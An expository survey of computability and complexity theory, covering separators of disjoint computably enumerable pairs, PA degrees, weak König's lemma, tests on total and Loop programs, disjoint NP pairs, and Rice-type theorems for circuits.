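An ordinary halting oracle can decide which case applies, because if a tree is finite, a search can confirm this in finitely many steps. The tree stays infinite throughout, and some branch S remains after every removal. The halting oracle can therefore decide whether any given program with access to S halts, even though S may not be computable.

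A low set S cannot compute K, the set of programs that halt on their own number. The usual halting argument also works for programs with an oracle, so K cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use K. If S computed K, the halting problem for programs that use S would be at least as hard as the one for programs that use K. K could not solve it, so S would not be low.

Separating two disjoint c.e. sets is therefore strictly easier than solving the halting problem, although some separators are as hard to compute as the halting problem. For example, K0 separates K0 from K1, and it computes K. The claim can also fail if the sets are not both c.e. The programs that perform a given action and those that never perform it have only one separator, and computing it is as hard as the halting problem.

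Jockusch and Soare proved another result about weak branches, the cone avoidance theorem. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) explains it in terms of Peano arithmetic: for any non-computable set X, being able to settle all the undecided sentences consistently does not help compute X. Similarly, every separator of an inseparable c.e. pair is non-computable, but for any non-computable X, some separator does not compute X.

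### Completing Peano arithmetic

Any separator of an effectively inseparable c.e. pair, even a low one, can compute an infinite branch through every infinite computable tree of yes-or-no strings, including trees unrelated to the pair.

For each node of such a tree, we run two searches in parallel. The first looks for proof that only finitely many nodes lie above the "yes" side, and the second does the same for the "no" side. Let C be the set of nodes where the first search succeeds first, and D the set where the second does. These sets are c.e. and disjoint, so by universality a separator of the original pair lets us compute a separator of C from D. Starting at the root, we take the "no" side when this separator puts the node with C, and the "yes" side otherwise. If only one side is infinite, this rule picks it, and if both are, either works.

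A completion of Peano arithmetic is a consistent set of sentences that contains every theorem and, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. To find one, we can number the sentences and build a tree in which each string of length n records a choice to accept or reject each of the first n sentences. We remove a string if one of the first n proofs shows that its choices contradict the axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the tree is infinite, and its infinite branches are the completions. Any separator of an effectively inseparable c.e. pair therefore computes a completion. Conversely, every completion separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

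A set has PA degree if it computes a completion. Kučera and Slaman (2007), in *Low upper bounds of ideals*, attribute to Dana Scott and Robert Solovay the theorem that three kinds of set have the same range of computational strengths: completions, separators of effectively inseparable c.e. pairs, and sets that compute a branch through every infinite computable binary tree.

The low basis theorem implies that Peano arithmetic has a low completion, which cannot compute K. This completion is consistent and contains every sentence of arithmetic or its negation, but some of its sentences are false. Peano arithmetic proves "program e finishes on input e" whenever that is true, so the completion contains every true sentence of this form. If it contained no false ones, it would compute K. It must therefore contain the sentence for some program e that runs forever on input e.

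Some natural sources of extra power reach this level only if they compute the halting problem. Jockusch and Soare (1972) include a result of Scott and Tennenbaum that some completion is exactly as hard as the halting problem, but none is exactly as hard as a c.e. set easier than the halting problem. Bienvenu and Porter cite a similar theorem by Stephan that a random sequence has PA degree only if it computes the halting problem. Here, a sequence is random if it passes every test in a standard family of computable tests for randomness. *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* (2012) adds that if P has PA degree and A is a c.e. set that P does not compute, then P and A together compute the halting problem, even if neither can do so alone.

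Pairs that are inseparable but not effectively inseparable can have weaker separators. For example, the c.e. set B in Shoenfield's pair B and C is itself a separator, and it cannot compute a completion when it is easier than the halting problem. *On the theory of separation degrees* (2026) studies a ranking of disjoint pairs by difficulty, with the computably separable pairs of non-empty sets at the bottom.

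### Weak König's lemma

Reverse mathematics is the study of which axioms are needed to prove a theorem. Its usual starting point is the system RCA₀, which roughly guarantees only the sets computable from sets already given. Weak König's lemma is the further axiom that every infinite tree of yes-or-no strings has an infinite branch. RCA₀ cannot prove it, because the tree of separators for an inseparable c.e. pair has no computable branch.

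Over RCA₀, weak König's lemma is equivalent to the statement that any two lists with no number in common have a separator. The tree of separators gives one direction, and the two parallel searches give the other. Gasarch and Hirst (1994), in *Reverse Mathematics and Recursive Graph Theory*, contrast this with the statement that, for any list without repetitions, the set of all numbers on it exists. That statement is equivalent to the strictly stronger system ACA₀. So in reverse mathematics too, deciding a c.e. set takes more than separating two disjoint ones.

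The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* lists many well-known theorems equivalent to weak König's lemma, including Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Gasarch and Hirst discuss another, about graph colouring. If every finite part of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that joined points get different colours, so can the whole graph.

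We can build a graph whose two-colourings encode separators of A and B. We start with infinitely many upper and lower points, each kind numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and join every upper point to every lower point. For each program n, we add two points, a and b, and join them. If n appears on the list of A at step i, we join a to all lower points numbered i or higher, and b to all upper points numbered i or higher. If n appears on the list of B at step i, we do the same with upper and lower swapped. In any two-colouring, a has the same colour as the upper points if n is in A, and the same colour as the lower points if n is in B. The programs whose point a has the same colour as the upper points therefore form a separator, which we can compute from the colouring.

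The graph is computable, because the first m steps of the two lists are enough to check whether a is joined to lower point m. So if A and B are inseparable, the graph has a two-colouring but no computable one. Dwight Bean proved that such graphs exist, and that for any larger number of colours, some two-colourable computable graph has no computable colouring with that many. Bean also proved that every k-colourable computable graph has a low k-colouring.

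## What can be tested when every program is guaranteed to finish?

Suppose we are guaranteed that every program we test is total, meaning that it finishes on every input. The test must answer correctly on these programs but may do anything on others, including run forever. Without the guarantee, the programs that return 0 on input 0 are inseparable from those that return 1 on input 0. With it, we can separate them by running the given program on input 0, which always produces a result. We can separate the programs for any two different total functions in the same way, using an input where the functions differ.

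The program e that does the opposite of what a test T answers is no longer a counterexample. It begins by running T on its own code, so it finishes only if T does. If T runs forever on e, then e is not total, and T only has to be correct on total programs. T runs forever on e when it works by running the given program.

The guarantee that every program finishes helps only because the test may run forever on programs that don't always finish. If T had to answer on every program but only had to be right about total ones, e would be total and T would be wrong about it.

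### Deciding a property by running the program

A test decides a property of total functions if, on every total program, it finishes and correctly determines whether the program's function has the property. Some tests never read the code. They run the program on one input, use the result to choose the next input, and answer after finitely many runs, the number of which can depend on the results. One example, from *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primite recursive functions* (Matos, 2015), is whether f(1), …, f(n) are all prime, where n = f(0). A test can run the program on 0 to find n, then on 1, …, n.

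Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved in 1957 that tests of this kind can decide every property of total computable functions that any test can decide. Ceitin proved the same theorem independently. According to *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021), Ceitin's version, published in 1962, covers a more general class of spaces. One consequence of the theorem is that for any decidable property and any total computable function f, there is a number k such that every total computable function that agrees with f on all inputs below k has the property if and only if f does.

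The proof in Moschovakis (2019), *Recursion and computation*, again uses a program that runs the test on itself. Let T be a test that decides the property, and let a be a program for a function f that has it. Consider this program:

```
program z, on input t:
    run T on the code of z for t steps
    if T has not answered "yes" by then:
        run a on t and return the result
    otherwise:
        k = number of steps T took to answer "yes"
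        search for a function c that
            agrees with a on all inputs below k,
            returns 0 from some point on, and
            gets the answer "no" from T
        return c(t)
```

T must answer "yes" on z, because otherwise z would compute f and T would have to answer "yes". If T takes k steps to do so, then z agrees with f on all inputs below k. If the search found a function c, then z would compute c, and T would have to answer "no" on z, as it does on c. But T answers "yes" on z, so the search fails. Therefore every function that agrees with f below k and returns 0 from some point on has the property.

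To extend this to functions that do not end in zeros, suppose that a total computable function g agrees with f below k but lacks the property. Let y be a program that copies g on all inputs below k, keeps copying it until T has answered "no" on y, and returns 0 from then on. If T never answered "no", y would compute g, which lacks the property, so T should have answered "no". T therefore answers "no", and y computes a function of the kind that the search failed to find. So no such g exists.

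The program z searches only functions that end in zeros because we can list programs for all of them, and T finishes on each. The argument that the universal program U cannot be total also shows that no program can list all the total programs.

We can compute k from a by building z and timing T on it. Moschovakis uses this to build a test that needs only the values of a function g. The test goes through all programs a, building z each time with T's answer about a in place of "yes". It stops when T gives the same answer about a and z, and a's results match g's on all inputs below k. The argument above shows that T's answer is then right for g, even if a is not total.

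### Returning 0 everywhere

By the theorem, no test can decide whether a total program returns 0 on every input. For any k, the function that agrees with the zero function on inputs below k and returns 1 on all others lacks this property.

We can also use the halting problem to prove that no test decides whether a total program returns 0 everywhere. Given any program p, let q be the program that, on input t, runs p on p's own number for t steps and returns 1 if p has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Then q is total even if p runs forever, and q returns 0 everywhere exactly if p never finishes. A test for returning 0 everywhere would therefore solve the halting problem. No test decides whether two total programs compute the same function either, because such a test would let us compare any total program with one that always returns 0.

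An exercise in Moschovakis's notes gives a stronger result. Suppose a test approves every program that always returns 0. Then for any k, it also approves some total program that returns 0 on all inputs up to k but not on every input. One such program, m, returns 0 on all inputs up to k. On larger inputs, it keeps returning 0 until the test has approved m, and returns 1 after that. If the test never approved m, m would always return 0, so the test would have to approve it. The result holds even if the test sometimes runs forever or gives different answers to two programs for the same function.

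The theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Ceitin concerns a class of functions and its complement among all total computable functions. Two disjoint classes may leave out some total functions, and a separating test may give either answer on those. The proof then fails, because z or y may compute one of the omitted functions. Some pairs of classes that omit functions are still inseparable. For example, no test separates the programs that always return 0 from those that return 0 up to some input and 1 from then on, because q belongs to the first class if p never finishes and to the second if p finishes. Other pairs can be separated by a test that reads the program's code, but not by any test that only runs the program.

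### Friedberg's counterexample

A test confirms a property if it answers "yes" on every total program whose function has the property and on no other total program. It may run forever instead of answering "no". By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, if programs need not be total, any property we can confirm by reading the code can also be confirmed by running the program. Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that some properties of total programs can be confirmed by reading the code but not by running the program.

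Hoyrup and Rojas (2018), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, present Friedberg's example in terms of compression. A number is compressible if some program that prints it has fewer bits than the number's binary numeral. For example, 2 to the power of a million is compressible, because its numeral has 1,000,001 bits and a very short program can print it. Infinitely many numbers are incompressible, because for each m there are 2ᵐ numbers with at most m bits but only 2ᵐ − 1 programs with fewer than m bits, so at least one of those numbers needs a program of m bits or more and is therefore incompressible.

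Let F be the property that a function either returns 0 everywhere or has a compressible first non-zero input, meaning that the first input on which it does not return 0 can be printed by a program shorter than that input's numeral. We can confirm F from a program p for the function as follows. Adding instructions to p to try 0, 1, 2 and so on and print the first non-zero input gives a program only c bits longer than p, where c does not depend on p. So if the first non-zero input has more bits than p plus c, it is compressible. The test runs p on all inputs up to that length. If the results are all 0, it outputs "yes", because either the function is 0 everywhere or its first non-zero input is compressible. Otherwise, it runs all programs shorter than the first non-zero input's numeral in parallel, and outputs "yes" if one of them prints that input.

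A test that can only run the program cannot confirm F. Such a test would have to answer "yes" on the zero function after finitely many runs. Some incompressible number n is larger than every input used in those runs. The function that returns 1 on n and 0 on all other inputs gives the same results on those inputs, so the test would wrongly answer "yes" on it too.

Friedberg's original version, which Moschovakis gives in full, uses the program's number instead of its length. The test approves program e if it returns 0 on all of 0, 1, …, e. It also approves e if some program that passes this check has the same first non-zero input as e and returns the same value there. As with F, the test approves every program for the zero function, but no finite number of zeros guarantees approval. For any k, take a function that returns 0 up to k and then, on input k + 1, a value larger than any that programs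 0 to k return there. None of those programs computes this function, and any program with a higher number that does compute it fails the first check because its value at k + 1 is not 0. It also fails the second check, because only programs numbered up to k could provide a match, and none of them returns that value at k + 1.

Compression also gives a pair of classes with a gap that a test can separate if it reads the code, but not if it only runs the program. Let A contain the programs that always return 0, and B the total programs whose first non-zero input is incompressible. Given p, the test runs it on all inputs at most c bits longer than p, where c is a fixed constant, and answers "yes" exactly when every result is 0. The first non-zero input of a program in B must lie within this range, so the test is right on both classes, and it finishes on every total program. A test that only runs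 the program cannot do this, because for any finite set of inputs, some program in B returns 0 on all of them.

The test may give different answers for two programs that compute the same function, if that function is in the gap. For example, one such function returns 1 on 2 to the power of a million and 0 elsewhere. The test answers "yes" for a short program that computes it, because the test stops long before it reaches that input. If we pad the program with a million extra bits, the test reaches the input and answers "no".

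### The extra information in the code

In these examples, the test uses the code only to run the program and to measure its length. Hoyrup and Rojas proved that nothing else in the code helps to confirm a property of total functions. If a test can confirm a property from a program for a total function f, another test can confirm it from the values of f and any upper bound on the length of the shortest program for f.

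To see why, suppose that M confirms a property from code, and that we can run f and know that some program of at most k bits computes it. For any two programs a and b of at most k bits, let p(a, b) be the following program:

```
program p(a, b), on input t:
    run M on the code of p(a, b) for t steps
    if M has not answered "yes" by then: run a on t and return the result
    otherwise: run b on t and return the result
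```

We look for a program a such that M answers "yes" on p(a, b) for every b of at most k bits. Let n be the largest number of steps M takes on any of these programs. If a and f give the same results on all inputs below n, we answer "yes". We try every a in parallel, since some may run forever.

If f has the property, this succeeds when a is a program for f. If it failed, M would never answer "yes" on some p(a, b). That program would then always behave like a, so it would compute f and M would have to answer "yes" on it, a contradiction. Conversely, suppose we answer "yes" because of some a, and let b be a program for f of at most k bits. Then p(a, b) behaves like a until M answers, and like f afterwards. Since a matches f on the earlier inputs, p(a, b) computes f. M answered "yes" on it, so f has the property.

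The same argument works for two classes when some programs belong to neither, because it only requires that M answer "yes" on every program in the first class and on none in the second. Applying the argument to M's "no" answers as well gives a test that separates the classes by running the program and using a bound on its length.

A program for f still contains more information than f's values and a bound on the program's length, because in general we cannot compute a program for f from the values and the bound. Hoyrup and Rojas prove this with functions like the one q computes, which returns 0 until a program p finishes, and 1 from then on. Suppose we could always compute a program from a function's values and a bound. Using a bound large enough for both the zero function and q, we compute a program for the zero function and note the largest input u whose value we used. If p finished only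 after more than u steps, q would also return 0 on every input up to u, so we would get the same program for q, which would be wrong. So p must finish within u steps or never, and we could solve the halting problem by running p for u steps. This extra information does not help to confirm properties, but Hoyrup and Rojas found more complex tasks involving partial functions where it does help.

### Languages in which every program finishes

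We can also guarantee that programs finish by restricting the language. In the Loop language, a program can set a variable to 0, add 1 to it, copy it, and repeat a block of instructions. The block repeats as many times as the value of a chosen variable when the loop starts, and nothing in the block can change that number. Every Loop program therefore finishes, although it may take an extremely long time. Loop programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include most functions in everyday use but not every total computable function.

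Loop programs are easy to list because we can recognise them by their syntax, unlike the total programs of an ordinary language. An ordinary program can run any Loop program on input 0 to decide whether it returns 0. No Loop program can do this for all Loop programs. If the test were a Loop program, another Loop program could run the test on its own code and do the opposite of the test's prediction, so the test would be wrong about that program.

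Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, as Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes. Matos had conjectured that, for Loop programs, reading the code does not let us decide anything that we could not decide by running the program. Mathieu Hoyrup gave a counterexample. Reading the code therefore helps in these cases:

| Programs | Does code help to decide a property? | Does code help to confirm a property? |
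|---|---|---|
| All programs | no (Rice) | no (Rice and Shapiro) |
| Total programs | no (Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Ceitin) | yes (Friedberg) |
| Loop programs | yes (Hoyrup) | yes (Hoyrup) |

Hoyrup's counterexample, from *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2018), is the property of being "anticomplex". A function is anticomplex if short programs can reproduce each initial part of it. The exact definition depends on how long a program we allow for each part. Here, a function f is anticomplex if, for every n, some Loop program of at most n + 1,000 characters returns f(0), …, f(n − 1) on the inputs 0, …, n − 1.

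We can decide from a Loop program's code whether the function f it computes meets the definition, even though the definition refers to every n. Suppose the program is 1,003 characters long. It computes f, so it meets the condition itself whenever n is at least 3, and we only need to check n = 0, 1 and 2. For each of these, we run every Loop program of at most n + 1,000 characters on the inputs below n and check whether one of them gives the same results as f. There are finitely many such programs and all of them finish, so the test always reaches an answer. The same method works for a Loop program of any length. If the program has at most 1,000 characters, f meets the definition and no checks are needed.

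A test that only runs the program cannot decide this property. Suppose it returns "yes" for some function f after using only inputs below n. Only finitely many Loop programs have at most n + 1,001 characters, so we can choose a number v that none of them returns on input n. Let g agree with f on inputs below n, return v on input n, and return 0 on all larger inputs. A Loop program can compute g from a table of its first n + 1 values. The test gets the same results on g as on f and returns "yes", but no Loop program of at most n + 1,001 characters reproduces g(0), …, g(n). Running the program can refute the property, because any failure occurs at some particular n, but it cannot confirm it.

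The corresponding property for ordinary total programs, where any program may be used to reproduce the initial parts, is harder to test. We can still confirm it from the code, because the length of the given program again leaves only finitely many values of n to check, and for each we can wait until a short enough program gives the right results. But if no such program exists, we may wait forever, because some candidates may never finish. For Loop programs, we can compute the length of the shortest one that reproduces a given list of values, so we can also recognise when the property fails.

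Hoyrup showed that every decidable or confirmable property of Loop programs is built from two kinds of condition. One fixes the function's values on finitely many inputs. The other requires the function to be anticomplex for some allowance h, where h(n) is computable, never decreases and grows without limit. A property is confirmable exactly when a program can list pairs of these conditions, one of each kind, so that the functions with the property are those that satisfy both conditions in at least one pair. It is decidable exactly when both it and its complement have such a list. The theorem also holds for other languages in which every program finishes, provided that a single program can list and run all the programs in the language. Hoyrup's examples include languages for the polynomial-time functions and for the functions that are provably total in Peano arithmetic.

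As with total programs in general, the useful information in the code is an upper bound on length, but the proof is easier for Loop programs. Suppose a test M confirms a property from code, and we have a bound on the length of some Loop program that computes f. The bound leaves a finite list of Loop programs, at least one of which computes f. We run M on every program on the list while comparing their results with those of f on more and more inputs. We answer "yes" once each program has either received a "yes" from M or given a different result from f. A program that computes f never gives a different result, so M must have answered "yes" on it. With ordinary programs, some candidates might run forever without giving a different result or getting an answer from M, which is why Hoyrup and Rojas needed self-reference.

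Many simple questions remain undecidable for Loop programs. The program q, which runs p for t steps on input t, needs only a loop with t repetitions, so we can write it as a Loop program. So no test can decide whether a Loop program returns 0 everywhere. If we swap the outputs 0 and 1, the same argument shows that no test can decide whether a Loop program ever returns 0.

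## What remains of the limit when time and memory are bounded?

Any finite collection of programs has a computable separator, because a lookup table can store the right answers. The remaining difficulty is finding the table and having enough time and memory to use it. A full table for programs of at most 1,000 bits would have 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 entries.

No total program can write out a correct table for every length, because such a program would separate the programs that return 0 on input 0 from those that return 1. Even a short table can be hard to complete. Researchers needed decades, for example, to work out which five-state Turing machines halt when started on an empty tape.

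The table can exist even though the program e does the opposite of what the test answers. Because e contains the whole test, including the table, it is far longer than 1,000 bits and has no entry in the table.

### Machines with fixed memory

A machine with a fixed amount of memory either halts or repeats itself. Suppose m bits record everything that affects its next step, including its place in the program, and it receives no input after it starts. It then has at most 2ᵐ states, and each state determines the next. If the machine is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat a cycle forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts, and what it returns if it does, by running it for 2ᵐ steps.

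Running a machine until it halts or repeats a state can take a long time even if its memory is tiny. With 64 bits there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and going through them all at a billion steps per second would take about 585 years. With one kilobyte there are more than 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Many machines repeat a state much sooner. We can detect a repeat by running two copies of the machine, one twice as fast as the other. If the machine enters a cycle, the two copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time. The copies need at least twice as much memory as the machine.

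A machine that reads input as it runs may return to a state and then do something different, but it still has only finitely many states. A recurrent neural network, for example, reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of D numbers after each symbol. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that if each number has k bits, a machine with 2^(kD) states can accept the same strings. To find out whether the network accepts any string, we mark its initial state, then every state that some next symbol leads to, and so on until no new states appear. With only ten 8-bit numbers, there may be 2⁸⁰ states to mark, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

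### Tests with a time limit

Suppose a test T always answers within t(n) steps on a program of n bits. As before, let e be the program that runs T on its own code and returns 1 if T answers "yes" and 0 if T answers "no". If e has n bits, it spends at most t(n) steps running T, plus d steps writing out its own code and returning the result. T is wrong about e, so T does not separate the programs that return 0 within t(n) + d steps from those that return 1 within the same number of steps. The number d is fairly small, because writing out n bits takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n.

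For example, suppose T takes at most a million steps on any program of up to 10,000 characters, and e has 10,000 characters and takes 20,000 steps for everything except running T. Then e finishes within 1,020,000 steps, and T is wrong about it. A second test, with a limit of a hundred million steps, can run e and see what it returns, even if simulating each step of e takes dozens of steps. But the same construction gives a program that takes slightly more than a hundred million steps and that the second test gets wrong.

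A test with enough extra time can run a program on a given input, but no test is right about all programs that have slightly more time than it does. If the programs have no time limit, no total test has enough time for all of them, which is the original theorem. Complexity theorists use the timed argument to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that programs can solve more problems given sufficiently more time.

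### Checking every input

Running a program on one input shows only what it does on that input. To find out whether it ever returns 1 on an n-bit input, we may have to run it on all 2ⁿ inputs. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so checking them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

A test that can only run the program cannot do much better than trying every input. If the program returns 1 on a single n-bit input chosen at random and 0 on all others, the chance that q runs include that input is at most q/2ⁿ. Otherwise the test sees only zeros. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, state that in this setting any deterministic or randomised test needs time at least proportional to 2ⁿ, and any quantum test needs time at least proportional to 2^(n/2).

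A test that reads the code might be faster. Complexity theorists often study this question using Boolean circuits instead of programs, so that they don't have to consider endless runs. A circuit is a finite network of "and", "or" and "not" gates without loops. It takes a fixed number n of input bits, and we can compute its output by evaluating each gate once. Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on at least one input. In 2017, Impagliazzo and colleagues knew of no non-trivial lower bound on the time this takes. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that it takes at least 2^(αn) steps for some α > 0, and most researchers believed the hypothesis at the time of *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), according to that paper.

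An efficient test for circuit satisfiability would imply another limit, that some function computable in exponential time has no small circuits. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* presents this theorem from a paper by Karp and Lipton, who credited it to Meyer. If every function computable in exponential time had small circuits, the test would let us solve in polynomial time every problem that can be solved in 2ⁿ steps. Polynomial time means a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and the time hierarchy theorem rules out solving all these problems that fast.

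### Pairs that no fast test separates

P is the class of sets that a program can decide in polynomial time. A set is in NP if each of its members has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The set of satisfiable circuits is in NP, because an input on which a circuit outputs 1 is a certificate for that circuit. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as circuit satisfiability, is NP-complete. NP sets resemble c.e. sets in that we can confirm membership but may have no comparable way to rule it out.

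A disjoint NP pair consists of two sets A and B in NP with no member in common. Glaßer, Selman and colleagues (2003), in *Disjoint NP-Pairs*, call such a pair P-inseparable if no polynomial-time test separates A from B. With a time limit, it no longer matters whether the test has to finish on inputs outside the two sets. Suppose a partial decider answers within n³ steps on every member of A or B of length n, but may run forever on other inputs. If we stop it after n³ steps and answer "no" when it has not yet answered, we get a test that always finishes and still separates A from B. We cannot do this for inseparable c.e. sets, because no computable time limit is long enough for every member of both sets.

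*The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) studies such tasks to describe code-breaking. In its model, a key generator turns a secret string X into a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message M with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. Cracking the system means finding M from the public key and the encrypted message C. This becomes a yes-or-no question if we add a guess M′ and ask whether M′, read as a number, is at least as large as M. The question makes sense only if the key comes from the generator and C is the encryption of some message, so a test may give either answer on other inputs.

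The "yes" inputs and the "no" inputs each form a set in NP. X and M together are a certificate, which we can check by running the generator on X, encrypting M, and comparing M with M′. The two sets are disjoint because different messages have different encryptions under the same key. With a polynomial-time separator, we could find an n-bit message by binary search in about n guesses. So if no polynomial-time program can crack the system for all keys and messages, the pair is P-inseparable.

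Even and colleagues also explain why an attacker needs only a separator. It might be hard to decide whether a key and an encrypted message are genuine, which would make the set of "yes" inputs hard to decide. But an attacker who has intercepted a genuine message does not need to check this. A program that finds M for genuine messages makes the system useless, even if it outputs nonsense for other inputs. Inseparability alone does not make a system secure, because it guarantees only that some cases are hard, and a secure system must be hard to crack in almost all cases.

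Grollmann and Selman proved that P-inseparable pairs exist if P differs from UP, the class of NP sets with a checker that accepts at most one certificate per input. We can prove this with the guessing question, using the certificate in place of the message. We use a separator to narrow down the only possible certificate for x, then check whether the result is valid. If x has no certificate, the check fails.

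They also proved that if there is a P-inseparable pair A and B, there is one in which both sets are NP-complete. Let A* be the set of pairs (x, φ) with x in A and φ a satisfiable formula, and define B* in the same way from B. If we fix x in A, deciding whether (x, φ) is in A* means deciding whether φ is satisfiable, so A* is NP-complete, and so is B* by the same argument. If we instead fix an always-true φ, any separator of A* from B* also gives a separator of A from B, so A* and B* are P-inseparable too.

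If P = NP, then A itself separates any disjoint NP pair (A, B) in polynomial time, so P-inseparable pairs can exist only if P ≠ NP. Fortnow, Lutz and Mayordomo note in *Inseparability and Strong Hypotheses for Disjoint NP Pairs* (2009) that nobody knew whether the converse holds. From an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, they proved that for every k there is a disjoint NP pair that no test can separate in time 2^(nᵏ). The assumption concerns strategies for betting at fair odds on whether each string in turn belongs to a set. It is roughly that no single efficient strategy wins without limit on every set in NP.

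The idea is to take a set R in NP that looks random to efficient strategies and use its strings as coin tosses, where a string counts as heads if it is in R. For the nth string, we make two groups of log n tosses. We put the string in A if the first group is all heads, and in B if the second group is. If the tosses were truly random, each group would be all heads with probability 1/n, so A and B would be infinite. Both groups would be all heads with probability 1/n², so the overlap would be finite and we could remove it. Certificates for the strings that came up heads show that A and B are in NP. The full proof modifies this construction because R only looks random.

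*Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) describes disjoint NP pairs based on the cryptographic systems RSA and Diffie–Hellman. Under its stricter condition, a pair is hard if no family of polynomial-size circuits separates it, even with a different circuit for each input length. A lookup table could separate the pair at any given length n, but it could need 2ⁿ entries. Suitable cryptographic protocols would give hard pairs, but nobody had proved that hard pairs exist without assuming that such protocols do. A proof without that assumption would also show that P ≠ NP.

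For some pairs of sets outside NP, every separator is NP-hard. Even and colleagues consider the problem of deciding which of two formulas is satisfiable, given that exactly one is. With a test that always does this correctly, we can decide whether any formula is satisfiable. We set its first variable to 0 and to 1, run the test on the two resulting formulas, and continue with the one it selects until every variable has a value. If only one of the two is satisfiable, the test selects it, and if both are, either choice is satisfiable. The original formula is satisfiable exactly if the final values make it true.

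Even, Selman and Yacobi conjectured that every disjoint NP pair has a separator that is not NP-hard. If this is true, no public-key system is NP-hard to crack. The corresponding statement about c.e. pairs is true, because by the low basis theorem every disjoint c.e. pair has a separator that does not compute the halting problem.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an ICLR 2026 paper, proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

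### Rice's theorem for circuits

We can decide any computable property of the function a circuit computes by first evaluating the circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs. A version of Rice's theorem for circuits must therefore state that such properties are hard to decide, not undecidable. Borchert and Stephan noticed that the obvious version, which says that every nontrivial property is hard, is false (recounted in Chapman and Williams, 2021, *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*). For example, whether a circuit outputs 1 on a particular input depends only on its function, but we can check this quickly by evaluating the circuit once.

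Borchert and Stephan studied counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1 (for example, "at least one" or "an odd number"). They proved that every non-trivial counting property is at least as hard as every problem in UP. For any such property, there is a number k such that exactly one of k and k + 1 has the property. Given a problem in UP and an instance x, we build a circuit that outputs 1 on k fixed inputs and also on an encoding of the certificate for x, if there is one. The circuit therefore outputs 1 on k + 1 inputs if x has a certificate and on k if it does not, so we can use a test for the counting property to decide whether x has a certificate.

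Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, extended this to problems where the number of certificates has a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is two, and that infinitely many numbers have the property and infinitely many lack it. We can build a circuit that always outputs 1 on a inputs, plus b more for each certificate and c more if there are two. The total is a, a + b or a + 2b + c for zero, one or two certificates. We choose a without the property, then b so that a + b has it, and then c so that a + 2b + c has it. If only finitely many numbers have the property, or only finitely many lack it, the problem is as hard as satisfiability or its complement.

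The Black-Box Hypothesis, from 2001, is another attempt to adapt Rice's theorem. Under this hypothesis, if an efficient randomised test can decide a property of a circuit's function by reading the circuit, another can do so by running the circuit and using a bound on its size. This resembles Hoyrup and Rojas's theorem that, for total programs, a bound on length is the only extra information in the code that helps to confirm a property. The hypothesis would imply P ≠ NP, because a test that only runs the circuit cannot decide satisfiability quickly. It was still open when Chapman and Williams wrote.

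Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if there is a fairly efficient algorithm for circuit satisfiability, and they prove this for some kinds of counterexample. Suppose an efficient test reads a circuit and decides whether the function it computes has a certain property. Suppose also that, for some function f with a small circuit, changing f's output on any one of a large share of inputs changes whether f has the property. To check whether a circuit C is satisfiable, we first apply a randomised method of Valiant and Vazirani. If C is satisfiable, this has a reasonable chance of producing a circuit that outputs 1 on exactly one input; if not, it produces one that never outputs 1. We then shift the new circuit's inputs by a random amount and reverse f's output wherever the shifted circuit outputs 1. If the test's answer changes, C is satisfiable.

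The hypothesis fails for pairs of classes, where a test may give any answer on some circuits, if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The counterexample uses functions that contain a secret bit. Roughly, such a function outputs the bit when its input is code that behaves like the function. Anyone who has a circuit for the function can use that circuit as the input, but someone who can only run the function has no such code to supply. The actual construction is more complicated because a circuit's input is too short to hold the circuit's own code.

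Chapman and Williams proved versions of the hypothesis for much weaker tests, such as polynomial-size circuits of constant depth. These circuits cannot compute whether a string y contains an odd number of 1s. Let C₁ and C₂ be circuits for two different functions, and let D_y be a circuit that computes whether y contains an odd number of 1s, then behaves like C₁ if it does and like C₂ if not. The description of D_y is the same for all y of a given length except where it contains the bits of y, so it is easy to produce. A constant-depth test that separated the circuits for the two functions could therefore compute whether y contains an odd number of 1s, which is impossible. The programs h(e) carried inseparability over from K0 and K1 in the same way.

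A small circuit can also describe a very large graph: given the numbers of two vertices, it outputs whether an edge leads from the first to the second. Geniet, Goubault-Larrecq and Perrot (2026), in *Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions*, study properties of such graphs that a formula can express using quantifiers over vertices and sets of vertices. These properties are decidable because the input fixes the number of vertices, whereas Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite models of every size. But testing a property is NP-hard or coNP-hard if, among the graphs within some fixed limit on clique-width, infinitely many have the property and infinitely many lack it. Clique-width measures how complicated it is to assemble a graph from simple pieces.

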